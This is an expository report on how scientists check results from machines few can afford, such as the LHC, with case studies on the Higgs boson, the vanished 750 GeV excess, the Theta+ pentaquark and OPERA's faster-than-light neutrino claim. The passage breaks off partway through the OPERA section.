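# Independent replication when only a few can afford to build the machine or model

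## What replication means when there is only one machine

In independent replication, a second group of researchers tests a scientific claim by gathering its own evidence. This is the usual remedy for error in science, since a claim that rests on one team's luck, mistake or wishful thinking will tend to fail when another team tests it. Some fields can afford to repeat many experiments. The Open Science Collaboration, a network of psychologists, repeated 100 published experiments and judged that only 39% or 47% of the original findings had held up, depending on the standard of success (recounted in Laymon and Franklin, 2021, *Replication Part I*).

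Other results depend on something that only one or a few groups can pay for. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets, collides protons at a higher energy than any other machine. A worldwide array of telescopes is also hard to duplicate, as is a large AI model that only a few companies can afford to train. This section calls these expensive things artifacts. People who doubt a result from an artifact usually cannot build another one, so they have to ask which lesser checks they can still do and how much each can show.

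Even a second machine may not settle a result, as two neutrino experiments show. Neutrinos are very light particles that come in three known types and change type as they travel. In the 1990s the LSND experiment at Los Alamos, using a beam made up mostly of muon neutrinos, counted more electron neutrinos than the three-type theory allows over so short a distance. MiniBooNE, a later experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, tested the claim with a new detector and a different beam, and also found too many. A fourth type of neutrino might explain both results. But Junk and Lyons (2021) point out in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* that it would have to be "sterile", because measurements at LEP, the LHC's predecessor, allow only three light neutrinos that interact with the Z boson. Some muon neutrinos would also have to change into this sterile type on their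 way to becoming electron neutrinos. Physicists can look for the resulting shortfall of muon neutrinos in any muon-neutrino beam, without rebuilding LSND or MiniBooNE.

### Reproduction, reanalysis, replication and the second build

Fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" differently. Computational scientists say "reproduce" when somebody reruns the original data and code, but in 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery used "replicate" for the same act. This report follows the definitions in the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Reproduction means getting consistent results using the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replication means getting consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question and each collect their own data.

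Rerunning the old code on the old data is the weakest of the checks. Particle physicists do it routinely: when a graduate student leaves, the successor's first task is to reproduce the old result, and any discrepancy usually comes from a simple mistake. Junk and Lyons point out that reproduction tests the integrity of the computing but not the assumptions or the quality of the data, so a result based on wrong assumptions or bad data can still be reproduced. Even this check is seldom complete in particle physics, because calibrating a detector and turning its raw signals into particle tracks take so much work that a collaboration tends to do them once and share the output. This leaves it unclear how many steps an outsider must redo before claiming to have reproduced a result.

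Reanalysis keeps the data and changes the method or the team. The psychology textbook chapter *Replication* calls this a robustness check. The National Academies describe a well-known case from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth turns slightly negative, at −0.1%, in countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of national output. Three years later, other researchers found that Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet left out five countries and contained further errors. The National Academies give the corrected figure as +2.2%. Rerunning the spreadsheet unchanged would have returned −0.1% every time. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the mistake but denied that it much affected their central message. Reanalysis cannot repair the data, though. At the LHC's two largest detectors, protons collide about a billion times a second, and the electronics can record at most about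 a thousand of those events, which automatic filters select on the spot. If the filters discard important events, later analysts cannot recover them.

Junk and Lyons draw the line between these categories differently. They count a study as a replication if its data, its analysis technique or both differ from the original. They cite the National Academies for this definition, but the National Academies require new data. The difference matters when there is only one machine or model and one data set, because under the looser definition a second team that reanalyzes the same data with new software counts as replicating a result that nobody has measured twice. Physicists mostly avoid the word "replication" and speak of independent confirmation, or just confirmation if the two data sets overlap.

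Even the stricter definition covers the data but not the machine. According to Junk and Lyons, a common form of replication in particle physics is to run the same experiment for longer and analyse the new data. Chance errors will differ between the two runs, but a miscalibrated sensor will affect both. It is therefore useful to have a separate term for the strongest check. A second build is an independently constructed machine or model that can test a claim made with the first one. It can expose faults in the original apparatus that the other checks mostly miss.

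An exact copy of the first machine would be a poor choice for a second. Laymon and Franklin, a philosopher and a physicist, hold that the overriding purpose of replication is to find confounding causes, meaning influences other than the one under study that could have produced the result. Because simply repeating an experiment may repeat its deficiencies, they prefer an improved experiment that tests for the suspected causes. Collider laboratories follow much the same reasoning when they put several detectors of different design on one ring, as with ATLAS and CMS at the LHC, because exposing different technologies to the same collisions is more informative than duplicating one design. The drawback is that when two unlike detectors disagree, physicists must work out whether one is wrong, both are, or some unsuspected effect explains both results.

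Groups without the machine can also check part of a result at lower cost. Most measurements depend on other measured quantities, such as the response of a material to a passing particle, and an outside group can sometimes measure one of these inputs better. This tests only that input, so it is worth the effort only if the input contributes much of the uncertainty.

### Sigma, systematic uncertainty and blind analysis

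Physicists state how surprising a result is in sigma, where one sigma is the typical size of the random spread they expect. By convention, particle physicists claim "evidence" at three sigma and a discovery only at five. If nothing new were there, chance alone would produce a deviation of at least five sigma with a probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 3.5 million. Junk and Lyons note that effects of three and four sigma have often disappeared when more data came in, which supports a threshold far stricter than the 1 in 20 common in other sciences. They also warn that a high sigma rules out chance and little else, a warning that applies to nearly every case with a single artifact. An error that nobody has allowed for can produce a false discovery at any number of sigma.

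Systematic uncertainty is the allowance for errors that come from instruments, calibration or theory and push every reading the same way. Papers in particle physics usually state it separately from the random part, as in "80 ± 3 ± 2", so that readers can judge whether a longer run would help. More data reliably shrink the random part. They often shrink the systematic part too, because physicists can use them to study the detector, but more slowly and with no guarantee. The National Academies illustrate the problem with an archery target on which the arrows sit in a tight cluster far from the centre. Someone who could not see the bull's-eye would have good reason to think the shooting was accurate. The stated uncertainty also covers only the errors that somebody thought of, and Junk and Lyons say the most troublesome errors are those that the experimenters neglected or wrongly dismissed.

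Blind analysis means fixing every choice in the analysis before looking at the result. A team may tune its selection rules on simulated data before looking at the real data, or its software may add a hidden constant to the final number and remove it once the team has agreed to publish whatever comes out. This is meant to keep a group from steering towards the discovery it hopes for. It can also guard against what Laymon and Franklin describe as a bandwagon effect, in which experimenters keep hunting for faults until their answer matches the accepted one and then stop. Without blinding, two experiments may agree only because the later team knew what the earlier one had found.

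### How much a second check adds

All these checks are worth more the less they have in common, and a little arithmetic shows how much more. Suppose that each of *n* measurements carries two errors. One is its own, with typical size s_own, and differs from measurement to measurement; the other, with typical size s_shared, is the same for all of them. Averaging lets the separate errors partly cancel and does nothing to the common one. The variance of the average, which is the square of its typical error, is therefore

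s_own²/n + s_shared²

Suppose each measurement has a typical error of 9 units that is independent of the others, and a typical error of 7 units that all the measurements share. A single measurement then has a typical total error of √(81 + 49), or about 11.4, and the average of two has √(40.5 + 49), or about 9.5. A researcher who treated the errors as wholly independent would divide 11.4 by √2 and report 8.1, which is too confident. The gap widens with more measurements. The average of ten has a typical error of about 7.6, but the same researcher would report 3.6. Averaging more measurements can't bring the error below 7, because it doesn't reduce the shared part.

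Comparing the measurements doesn't reveal the shared error either, so two results can agree closely even when both are far off. Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared error, so the typical difference between them is √(2 × 81), about 12.7, whether that error is 7 or 700.

The second calculation concerns claims that are either right or wrong. Let each of two checks go wrong by itself with probability q = 0.05, and let some common cause (a theory both teams rely on, say, or a piece of software both use) mislead both at once with probability c = 0.02. Then the chance that both are wrong is

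c + (1 − c)q² = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025

or about 2.2%. With no common cause it would be 0.25%, nine times smaller. A third check of the same kind brings the figure down only to about 2.0%, whereas two checks that halved the common cause would reach about 1.2%. The numbers are invented, and the formula is slightly pessimistic, since two checks that go wrong separately may disagree and so give the error away. But the lesson does not depend on the exact inputs. Once q is small, effort is better spent on making the checks differ than on adding to their number.

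In practice, the difficulty is that c is unknown. A partial answer comes from psychology, where Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that agreement between methods proves little unless the methods also fail to agree when there is nothing to agree about. Karaca's *Two Senses of Experimental Robustness* discusses two physics experiments that differ on this point. A 1967 experiment on a rare decay of the kaon, an unstable particle, calculated the decay rate by two methods, which gave about 2.0 and 2.2 per 100,000. The experimenters took the average without examining how far the two methods were correlated. In the search for the top quark at Fermilab, the team running the CDF detector had three algorithms for spotting the debris of another particle, the bottom quark, and tried them on events that contained no bottom quarks. The algorithms made mistakes, but mostly different ones, which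 is evidence that any common cause was small, at least among the algorithms. The test could not reveal a fault in the detector that supplied all three with data.

### Whether all research should be replicable

These definitions draw on an older idea, that a result others cannot obtain again is hardly scientific. Karl Popper, whom the National Academies quote, thought that only repetition could convince scientists that they were not looking at an isolated coincidence. Rubin (2025), in *The replication crisis is less of a "crisis" in Lakatos' philosophy*, suggests that loyalty to Popper may be partly to blame for the alarm that followed failed replications in psychology and elsewhere. The National Academies hold that neither one successful replication nor one failure settles whether a claim is correct. They call a predominant focus on replicating individual studies an inefficient way to secure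 reliable knowledge, compared with reviewing all the evidence on a question together.

Some philosophers go further and argue that demanding replication is not fair to every kind of research. Leonelli (2018), in *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, uses "reproducibility" broadly, to include much of what the National Academies call replication. She argues that researchers can reach converging results without reproducing one another's work, and that trying to reproduce results has an overlooked use, which is to help researchers find out which variations matter. Because reproduction serves different purposes in different fields, she considers it misleading to pursue reproducibility uncritically as a value above all others.

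Her first claim fits costly artifacts well. The search for missing muon neutrinos is an example of convergence without repetition, and it may teach physicists more than a third LSND-type detector would. But the converging lines of evidence have to be independent, and the arithmetic above applies to them as much as to two runs of one experiment.

Guttinger (2020), in *The limits of replicability*, uses the name "new localism" for the view that serious trouble with replication is not general across science and that replicability should not be a universal standard. He is interested in the position but thinks localists need to explain which research the standard covers. Cost would be a bad criterion, because high cost is a reason to excuse researchers from a check but does not make their results more likely to be true. Davis-Stober, Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *How can we make sound replication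 decisions*, consider replication indispensable, but because money and researchers' time are limited, they argue that scientists have to choose which findings to test again.

Guttinger has also argued that replication is more common than it looks. *A new account of replication in the experimental life sciences* (2019) describes "microreplications", which depend on the controls that biologists build into their experiments. Particle physicists do something similar when they check that an analysis aimed at an unknown particle also finds a known one at its expected strength. A single machine can therefore replicate old results constantly, which provides good evidence about whether it works. This is weaker evidence about the new signal, which may depend on some part of the detector or the theory that the known particle never tested.

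Researchers also disagree about what counts as a replication. Psychologists distinguish direct replications, which copy the original procedure, from conceptual ones, which test the same idea by other means, and they argue over which are worth more. The resampling account in the philosophy of science is meant to dissolve this argument. On this account, an experiment consists of components, such as the people, the stimuli and the occasions of measurement, and a replication draws some of them afresh from the range the original claim covers, to see whether the result is reliable. A study that goes outside that range is a new experiment, and "conceptual replication" is a confused label for it. Whether MiniBooNE replicated LSND then depends on what LSND claimed. If the claim was about neutrinos, it covers any suitable beam and detector, and MiniBooNE drew a fresh sample of both. If it was only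 that this detector in this beam counted too many events, which would have interested few physicists, nobody could replicate it without the detector.

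## ATLAS and CMS, two detectors on one collider

No other laboratory can repeat the collisions of the Large Hadron Collider, so CERN built it with two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. They stand at different points on the ring, and each records its own collisions from the shared beams. A separate collaboration of more than 3,000 physicists runs each detector. When CMS physicists confirm an ATLAS result, they replicate it as an independent group with new data, but not with a fully separate machine, because both detectors depend on the same accelerator. The two experiments confirmed the Higgs boson in 2012, but in 2015 they also seemed to confirm a particle that turned out not to exist.

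### Why the detectors differ

Both detectors surround the collision point in layers. In the innermost layer, the tracker, a magnetic field bends the paths of charged particles, and the curvature gives their momentum. The calorimeters around the tracker stop most particles and measure their energy. An electromagnetic calorimeter measures electrons and photons, and a hadronic one measures particles made of quarks, such as protons. Muons, heavier relatives of the electron, pass through these layers into chambers on the outside.

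ATLAS and CMS use different magnet designs. *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2012) describes one superconducting coil with an inner diameter of 6 metres and a field of 3.8 tesla. The tracker and calorimeters sit inside the field, and the muon chambers sit in the steel that carries the field back around the outside. *Observation of a New Particle* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2012) describes a thin coil with a field of 2 tesla around the tracker alone. Three more magnets, each with eight coils, bend the muons in air beyond the calorimeters. ATLAS physicists can therefore measure a muon's momentum in both the tracker and the muon system, using different magnets, and combine the two values.

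The electromagnetic calorimeters also work on different principles. CMS has 75,848 crystals of lead tungstate, a dense, transparent material that gives off light when an electron or photon deposits energy in it. ATLAS alternates layers of absorber with liquid argon, so its physicists measure a sample of the energy and infer the rest. This makes the energy measurement somewhat less precise, but the ATLAS calorimeter has three layers in depth, and the finely divided first layer helps distinguish a single photon from a neutral pion, which decays into two photons close together. A mistake specific to the crystals or the liquid argon cannot affect both experiments.

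Detectors with different designs reveal more than copies would, and they also spread risk. Junk and Lyons point out that new technology is risky even after prototypes have worked, and that a technology well suited to one measurement may do badly at another. They also value the competition, because a rival gives each team a reason to make its analyses as sensitive as it can. Older colliders were built on the same policy, with five detectors at the PEP ring in California and four at LEP.

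### What they share and what they keep apart

ATLAS and CMS share everything that happens before the collision. They also share much of the theory and software that physicists use to work out what an ordinary collision should look like. Event generators simulate collisions according to theory, and another program, Geant, simulates the resulting particles' passage through the detector. For their Higgs searches, both collaborations used Geant and several of the same generators, including POWHEG, PYTHIA, HERWIG and MadGraph.

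The generators use parton distributions, which describe how a proton's momentum divides among its quarks and gluons. Theorists fit these distributions to earlier measurements. The ATLAS Collaboration estimated that they add an uncertainty of about 8% to the predicted rate of the main process that produces Higgs bosons, and that terms left out of the theoretical calculation add a similar amount. If these inputs were wrong, both collaborations' comparisons of the observed and predicted rates would be off in the same direction.

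Evidence that a particle exists depends less on these inputs. In the most sensitive searches, physicists look for a narrow peak above a smoother background. Both collaborations estimated much of that background from their own data by counting events in "control regions", selections in which the expected signal is negligible. Some backgrounds still came from theory. In the search for Higgs bosons decaying to four electrons or muons, the ATLAS team took the largest background from simulation, scaled to a calculated rate. Parton distributions matter more in precision work, such as measuring the mass of the W boson.

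The collaborations also share an overall statistical method, which CMS states it developed with ATLAS in a joint group on combining Higgs results. A common method makes the two results easy to compare, but a flaw in it would affect both. Such a flaw would be an example of the shared error in the previous section's arithmetic, though probably a small one, since statisticians outside both collaborations could examine the method.

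Each collaboration keeps its own data, calibration, analysis teams and internal review. Separate groups calibrate the detector for everyone in the collaboration, which makes it harder for a team to skew the calibration towards a result it hopes for. Junk and Lyons describe the review at CDF, the Fermilab detector, as typical. A working group questions the analysis and must approve it before anybody presents it outside. A committee of uninvolved colleagues then reviews the draft paper before the whole collaboration comments. Members who remain unconvinced can take their names off the paper.

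Each collaboration usually has its own statistics committee too. Junk and Lyons explain that results are confidential until their first release, and that physicists may distrust a competitor's advice, because the competitor benefits if the physicists are so cautious about their uncertainties that their result looks weak. The journal referees are often members of the rival collaboration, so independent review comes late, after thousands of authors may have talked themselves into the same argument.

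### The Higgs boson, July 2012

The Higgs boson was the last undiscovered particle of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces. The theory did not fix its mass, so physicists had to search a wide range. They measure mass in GeV, a unit in which a proton weighs about 1. By the end of 2011, searches had ruled out most of that range. Both collaborations had found a modest excess of events between 124 and 126 GeV, with a significance of 2.9 sigma at ATLAS and 3.1 sigma at CMS.

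Before the 2012 data arrived, each team already knew where its rival had seen a possible signal, so blind analysis mattered. The CMS physicists formally approved and fixed their procedures before looking at the region where a signal would lie. The ATLAS physicists tuned their two most sensitive searches on simulation and froze them before looking at the new data. In a third search, for decays to two W bosons, they kept the range from 110 to 140 GeV hidden until their predictions matched the data in control samples.

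On 4 July 2012 the two collaborations announced their results jointly, as *The missing piece of the puzzle* recounts (Franklin, 2017). ATLAS reported a signal of 5.9 sigma at a mass of 126.0 ± 0.4 ± 0.4 GeV, and CMS reported 5.0 sigma at 125.3 ± 0.4 ± 0.5 GeV, with the random uncertainty listed first in each case. The masses differ by 0.7 GeV. If the uncertainties are independent, the expected spread of that difference is √(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.5²), or about 0.85 GeV, so the measurements agree well.

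The agreement between different decays within each experiment was also informative. A Higgs boson can decay in several ways, which different parts of a detector record. At CMS the excess reached 4.1 sigma in pairs of photons and 3.2 sigma in decays through two Z bosons to four electrons or muons. The four-particle search rested on only 9 events near 125 GeV, where the physicists expected 3.8 from background and about 7.5 more from a Higgs boson. CMS also expected an excess of 1.4 sigma in decays to tau particles but found none, and it expected 1.9 sigma in decays to bottom quarks but found 0.7. Such shortfalls are unremarkable at that sensitivity, and CMS reported them with the other results.

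Fermilab's Tevatron, which collided protons with antiprotons, also provided some evidence. Its two detectors, CDF and DØ, together had a broad excess of 2.8 sigma at 125 GeV. This would have convinced few people by itself, but it did not depend on the LHC's beams, so it was the closest thing the Higgs boson had to a replication on a second machine.

### The 750 GeV excess and the look-elsewhere effect

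In December 2015, in the first results from the LHC's higher collision energy of 13 TeV (13,000 GeV), both collaborations reported more photon pairs than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV. Nothing in the Standard Model would produce a peak there. ATLAS put the excess at 3.6 sigma and CMS at 2.6. These figures rose to 3.9 and 3.4 in the 2016 journal papers, after further work and the addition of older data by CMS.

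All of these are local significances. A local significance measures how unlikely it is that background alone would produce so large an excess at this particular mass. But the physicists had searched a wide range of masses without choosing 750 GeV beforehand, and a bump at 600 or 900 GeV would have excited them as much. Looking in many places raises the chance of a false alarm, which is called the look-elsewhere effect. In Franklin's example, a prize is hidden in one of 100 boxes, and opening 30 boxes instead of one raises the chance of finding it from 1% to 30%.

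If background alone produces an excess of a given size with probability *p* in one place, then the probability of at least one such excess in *N* independent places is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

which is close to *Np* when *Np* is small. At three sigma *p* is 0.00135. With 100 places to look, the chance of a three-sigma bump somewhere is about 13%. In a real search the places overlap, because a detector cannot separate neighbouring masses sharply, so physicists estimate the effective number from simulations or formulas. The resulting figure is the global significance. It depends on the range. CMS's Higgs excess from 2011, at 3.1 sigma local, came to 1.5 sigma when the physicists allowed for a search from 110 to 600 GeV, and 2.1 sigma for the range from 110 to 145.

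For the 750 GeV excess, correcting from local to global significance reduced ATLAS's result from 3.9 to 2.1 sigma and CMS's from 3.4 to 1.6. ATLAS's correction raised the chance of a false alarm from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 55. In December, the global values had been about 2.0 sigma for ATLAS and below 1.2 for CMS.

| Excess | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson, 2011 data, local | 2.9 sigma | 3.1 sigma |
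| Higgs boson, July 2012, local | 5.9 sigma | 5.0 sigma |
| 750 GeV, 2016 papers, local | 3.9 sigma | 3.4 sigma |
| 750 GeV, 2016 papers, global | 2.1 sigma | 1.6 sigma |

The bump that later vanished first appeared with a higher local significance than the Higgs boson did. But theory required a Higgs particle somewhere, earlier searches had already narrowed the range of possible masses, and physicists could look for it in several kinds of decay.

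The agreement between the two detectors made the bump at 750 GeV hard to dismiss. Junk and Lyons observe that the look-elsewhere effect matters little when testing a claim at a stated mass, because the tester has only one place to look. Someone who treated ATLAS's bump as the claim and CMS's data as the test could fairly use CMS's local figure, which made the case seem strong. But there is no fixed rule for which searches count as "elsewhere". Junk and Lyons point out that a student may worry about chance bumps in one analysis, while the leader of a physics group has to worry about every analysis in the group. ATLAS and CMS were running a very large number of searches, and a coincidence somewhere among them is much less surprising than a coincidence in one chosen beforehand.

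Theorists began working on the excess before more data could test it. Fowlie (2021) writes in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"* that it prompted about 500 publications and many seminars. Then the collider delivered roughly four times as much data, and the excess disappeared at both detectors. Fowlie says this took about six months, but nearly eight passed between the announcement and the August 2016 conference where both collaborations showed the new data. As far as anyone knows, no fault in the beam, the software or the detectors caused the excess. Two well-separated experiments had upward fluctuations near the same mass.

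The five-sigma rule worked here, since neither collaboration claimed a discovery. Fowlie objects that the rule controls formal discovery claims but not the large amount of work physicists do on weaker anomalies, which he says come and go every year. He thinks physicists read a small *p* as stronger evidence than it is. He cites a bound showing that, under mild assumptions, data with a given *p* can shift the odds against "nothing there" by at most a factor of 1/(−e · *p* · ln *p*). For *p* = 0.05 that factor is about 2.5, so a reader who began undecided should still give at least 29% to "nothing there". ATLAS's global 2.1 sigma corresponds to *p* of about 0.018 and a factor of about 5. A reader who began undecided should still have given at least 16% to "nothing there", and one who began by giving a new particle 1 chance in 100 should have stayed at least 95% sure that there was none.

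Junk and Lyons replied to Fowlie that particle physicists normally use the threshold to limit the long-run rate of false discoveries, and don't read *p* as a measure of evidence. Fowlie answered that physicists would then have no reason to respond to anomalies below five sigma. His objection seems to fit how theorists behaved in 2016, when they did respond to such anomalies. It is less clear that they behaved badly, since a theorist who waits for five sigma will be late if the particle is real, and those who were wrong lost mostly their own time.

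### The Θ⁺ pentaquark, a particle that many experiments found

Smaller experiments produced a longer run of false agreement. Protons and neutrons each contain three quarks. Theorists had predicted a particle of four quarks and an antiquark, the Θ⁺ (theta-plus), with a mass near 1,530 MeV (an MeV is a thousandth of a GeV), about one and a half times a proton's. In 2002 physicists at LEPS, an experiment in Japan that fires photons at nuclei, announced a peak at 1,540 MeV. By the end of 2003 four experiments had published evidence at four to five sigma, and six more followed over the next couple of years. Some of the physicists received national prizes. The Θ⁺ was the only advance in particle physics on the American Institute of Physics's list of the physics news of 2003, according to *The Physics of the B Factories* (2014), a review of two large electron–positron experiments.

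Other groups looked for the Θ⁺ and did not find it, often with far more data. The review *Reviewing the Evidence for Pentaquarks* compares sample sizes by counting decays of a well-established particle, the Λ(1520), in the same data. LEPS had 25 Λ(1520) decays when it claimed 19 Θ⁺ events, while BaBar, in California, had about 100,000 and no sign of the Θ⁺. The null results did not settle the matter at once, because they mostly came from different kinds of collision, and a defender could argue that those collisions rarely make the particle. *Present status on experimental search for pentaquarks* (2014) still found such explanations possible.

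The answer came from repeating the original experiments as closely as possible with larger samples. Hicks (2007), in *Pentaquark Searches*, went through the first five published claims and the later test of each, and only LEPS's had survived, in a repeat by the LEPS group itself. The clearest tests came from CLAS, a detector at Jefferson Lab in Virginia:

- In 2003 the CLAS physicists had themselves reported a Θ⁺ peak of about five sigma from photons on deuterium. They repeated the measurement with six times the data, and the peak was absent. When they applied the better-known background shape to the old data, the old peak shrank to about three sigma.
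- SAPHIR, a German experiment, had claimed production on protons at a rate of 300 nanobarns, the unit for how often a reaction happens. CLAS tested the same reaction with more than ten times the data and found less than 1 nanobarn, even after applying SAPHIR's own selection rules.

In a 2005 conference talk, *The Rise and Fall of Pentaquarks in Experiments*, Schumacher counted more than 550 theory papers on pentaquarks in the three years since the first announcement. He thought the lack of convincing evidence was by then overwhelming.

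Most of the suspected reasons that so many groups went wrong together are errors of analysis, which the groups made separately but in the same direction. Nobody knew the shape of the background under the peaks well, and in CLAS's first data the points on either side of the peak happened to lie low, which made the peak look taller. Many early papers also divided the number of signal events *S* by the square root of the background *B*, which assumes that the background is known exactly. Hicks recommends S/√(B + V), where *V* is the variance of the background estimate. For a peak in old neutrino data with a claimed significance of 6.7 sigma, he read off about 17 signal events over a background of 15, which gives 4.4 sigma even with *V* at zero. If the background were uncertain by 4 events, *V* would be 16 and the significance would be 3.1 sigma.

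Selection rules made the problem worse. *Pentaquarks*, a review that plotted the first nine published signals with their error bars, warned that when events are few, any selection rule chosen during the search can change a peak's significance. Most of the samples were too small to choose the rules on one part and run the test on another. Junk and Lyons also list non-blind selection among the probable causes, along with poor background estimates and bad luck.

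The look-elsewhere effect also played a part. The reported masses ranged from 1,520 to 1,560 MeV, although each group claimed a narrow particle. A group that set out to confirm a peak at 1,540 MeV and accepted one at 1,525 had more than one place where a chance fluctuation could count as confirmation. In 2009 LEPS physicists still claimed the particle, at 5.1 sigma, but their measured mass had shifted to 1,524 ± 4 MeV.

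Schumacher calls the episode a bandwagon. In his account, groups rushed to join a wave of sightings between late 2002 and mid-2004, and then almost everybody reported null results. The dates fit this account, but a sociological explanation is hard to test, and the bad backgrounds might have produced many of the claims without a bandwagon.

Having two detectors on one ring worked well for checking pentaquark claims. At HERA, an electron–proton collider in Hamburg, the ZEUS group reported a signal for the Θ⁺ pentaquark. Physicists on H1, the other general-purpose detector, applied the same selection to data taken in the same period under nearly the same conditions and found no signal. H1 also claimed a heavier pentaquark containing a charm antiquark, at 5.4 sigma, and ZEUS did not find it in a much larger sample. In each case the second detector's result directly contradicted the claim, and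 defenders could not easily attribute the disagreement to a different kind of collision.

Ahn (2025), in *Light Pentaquark Searches with Hadron Beams*, writes that the CLAS null result, with about a hundred times the earlier data, brought the story of the Θ⁺ to its conclusion, but also that the particle "remains controversial". Some physicists find a peak in the same CLAS data when they keep only events in a certain range of momentum transfer. This claim has the same weakness as the early ones, because it depends on a selection within data that everyone has already seen. A search at J-PARC, a Japanese accelerator, found nothing, and Ahn discusses new searches there with kaon beams, which could form the particle more directly. LHCb, another LHC detector, did find pentaquarks in 2015, but they are much heavier and contain different quarks.

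### Public data from the LHC

CLAS could be run again at moderate cost, but outsiders who doubt an LHC result have to work with what the collaborations release. Traditionally they release graphs and tables, which usually omit the correlations between uncertainties in neighbouring points, so outsiders can't repeat the final fit exactly. For some analyses, ATLAS has begun to publish the full likelihood, the function that gives the probability of the data for every value of the quantities of interest and the uncertain inputs. Outsiders can then redo the final fit, but they have to trust all the earlier steps.

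In December 2020 CERN announced an open-data policy, which all four main LHC collaborations endorsed. They agreed to release the reconstructed collision data that physicists use for research, in which software has already turned the electronic signals into particles, along with matching simulations, software and documentation. Releases start about five years after the collisions, and the aim is to make all of this data public by the time an experiment closes. The policy does not cover the raw signals, which are too large and complex for outsiders to use. Outsiders can therefore redo the event selection and statistical analysis, but have to accept the collaboration's reconstruction. Because of the delay, public data would not have helped with the 750 GeV excess, which lasted eight months.

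CMS began releasing data earlier, in 2014, and outside researchers have used its data the most. In 2017 Jesse Thaler, a theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues used CMS collisions from 2010 to measure how energy divides when a quark or gluon splits in two. That release contained no simulated collisions, so they could not properly estimate the systematic uncertainties. Two years later Thaler and others searched the 2011 data for unknown particles decaying to pairs of muons, in a range that CMS had not covered in the same way, and found none. Both teams used the data to study new questions, not to check a published discovery. Physicists have less to gain from spending years rechecking a result that the other detector has already confirmed.

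Junk and Lyons list four barriers for anyone who tries, including the length of the analysis chain, which the previous section described. Another is the detector. Parts of it fail at times, and a particle leaves traces in several parts that an analyst must match up, so a release has to include all of those traces for each collision. A third is the labour of experts, who have to prepare the files and help strangers use them. Small collaborations may have nobody to spare for this work.

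The last barrier is that outsiders lack internal review. Inside a collaboration, reviewers catch analysts who forget a calibration factor or adjust the selection after seeing the result. Fowlie worries about the same problem on a larger scale, because huge public data sets and machine learning could let people sift through collisions until something looks significant, with no record of how many places they looked. He suggests that physicists might have to register their planned analyses before receiving otherwise open data, which would give outsiders something like the frozen procedures that ATLAS and CMS used in 2012.

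## The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

CERN planned ATLAS and CMS as a pair, but the next case depended on detectors that were close together for other reasons. The Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in central Italy, housed several neutrino experiments. Physicists built OPERA there to detect neutrinos that changed type on their way from CERN, about 730 kilometres away. ICARUS recorded neutrinos from the same beam, LVD was designed to detect neutrinos from collapsing stars, and Borexino measured those from the Sun.

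In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos from CERN were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. Under special relativity, a neutrino cannot travel faster than light, and at this beam's energy it should be slower by less than 1 part in 10¹⁹, far too little to measure. Any real lead would have overturned basic physics.

### How OPERA timed the flight

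Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, describe the method in a paper that they corrected in July 2012. They needed a distance and a time, and the time was harder, because clocks in two countries had to agree to within a few nanoseconds. The timing chain had five links:

1. At CERN, protons on their way to a graphite target pass through a monitor that records the beam current. Electronics stamp the record with the time, after a cable delay of 580 ± 5 nanoseconds. The protons' collisions in the target produce short-lived particles, which decay into neutrinos.
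2. Two GPS receivers of the same model, one at CERN and one on the surface at Gran Sasso, each work with a caesium clock and watch the same satellites at the same moments. This ties the two sites' clocks together to about 2 nanoseconds. The laboratories' standard receivers were good only to about 100.
3. Every millisecond the surface clock at Gran Sasso sends a light pulse down 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre to OPERA's master clock. The team measured this delay in 2006 as 40,996 ± 1 nanoseconds, and a check in 2007 agreed.
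4. The master clock synchronises itself to that signal every 0.6 seconds and relies on its own oscillator in between. It passes the time on to the detector's electronics, which takes another 4,263 nanoseconds.
5. A neutrino that strikes the detector or the rock in front of it produces charged particles, which make plastic strips glow. The electronics stamp the first flash, about 60 nanoseconds late on average.

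Surveyors extended GPS measurements down a motorway tunnel to the detector and calculated its distance from the beam monitor as 731,278.0 metres, give or take 20 centimetres. Light would take 2,439,281 nanoseconds to cover that distance, plus 2.2 nanoseconds to account for the Earth's rotation during the flight. The physicists subtracted the neutrinos' measured travel time from the time light would need and called the difference δt, which is positive if the neutrinos arrived before light would have.

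The beam added another difficulty. CERN released its protons in pulses 10,500 nanoseconds long, and any proton in a pulse might have produced the neutrino that OPERA detected. The team therefore added up the recorded proton pulses to get a curve W(t), the probability that a neutrino set out at time t within the pulse. They then looked for the shift that best fitted the neutrino arrival times t₁, t₂, … (with light's travel time already subtracted) to this curve, by maximising

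L(δt) = W(t₁ + δt) × W(t₂ + δt) × …

Most of the information about δt comes from the edges and ripples of the pulse. With 15,223 neutrinos, the method measured δt to within 7 or 8 nanoseconds, less than a thousandth of the pulse's length.

### The claim and OPERA's own repeat

Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, quote OPERA's claim that neutrinos arrived 57.8 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a random uncertainty of 7.8 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of +8.3 or −5.9. The combined uncertainty is about 10 nanoseconds, so the lead was about six sigma, enough for a discovery by the usual rule. It implied that neutrinos travelled faster than light by about 1 part in 42,000.

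Earlier measurements could not settle the question. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within 2 parts in a billion, but their energies were more than a thousand times lower than those of OPERA's neutrinos. MINOS, an American experiment with a similar beam and distance, had found a lead over light that works out to about 125 ± 71 nanoseconds, which was compatible with both OPERA's claim and no lead.

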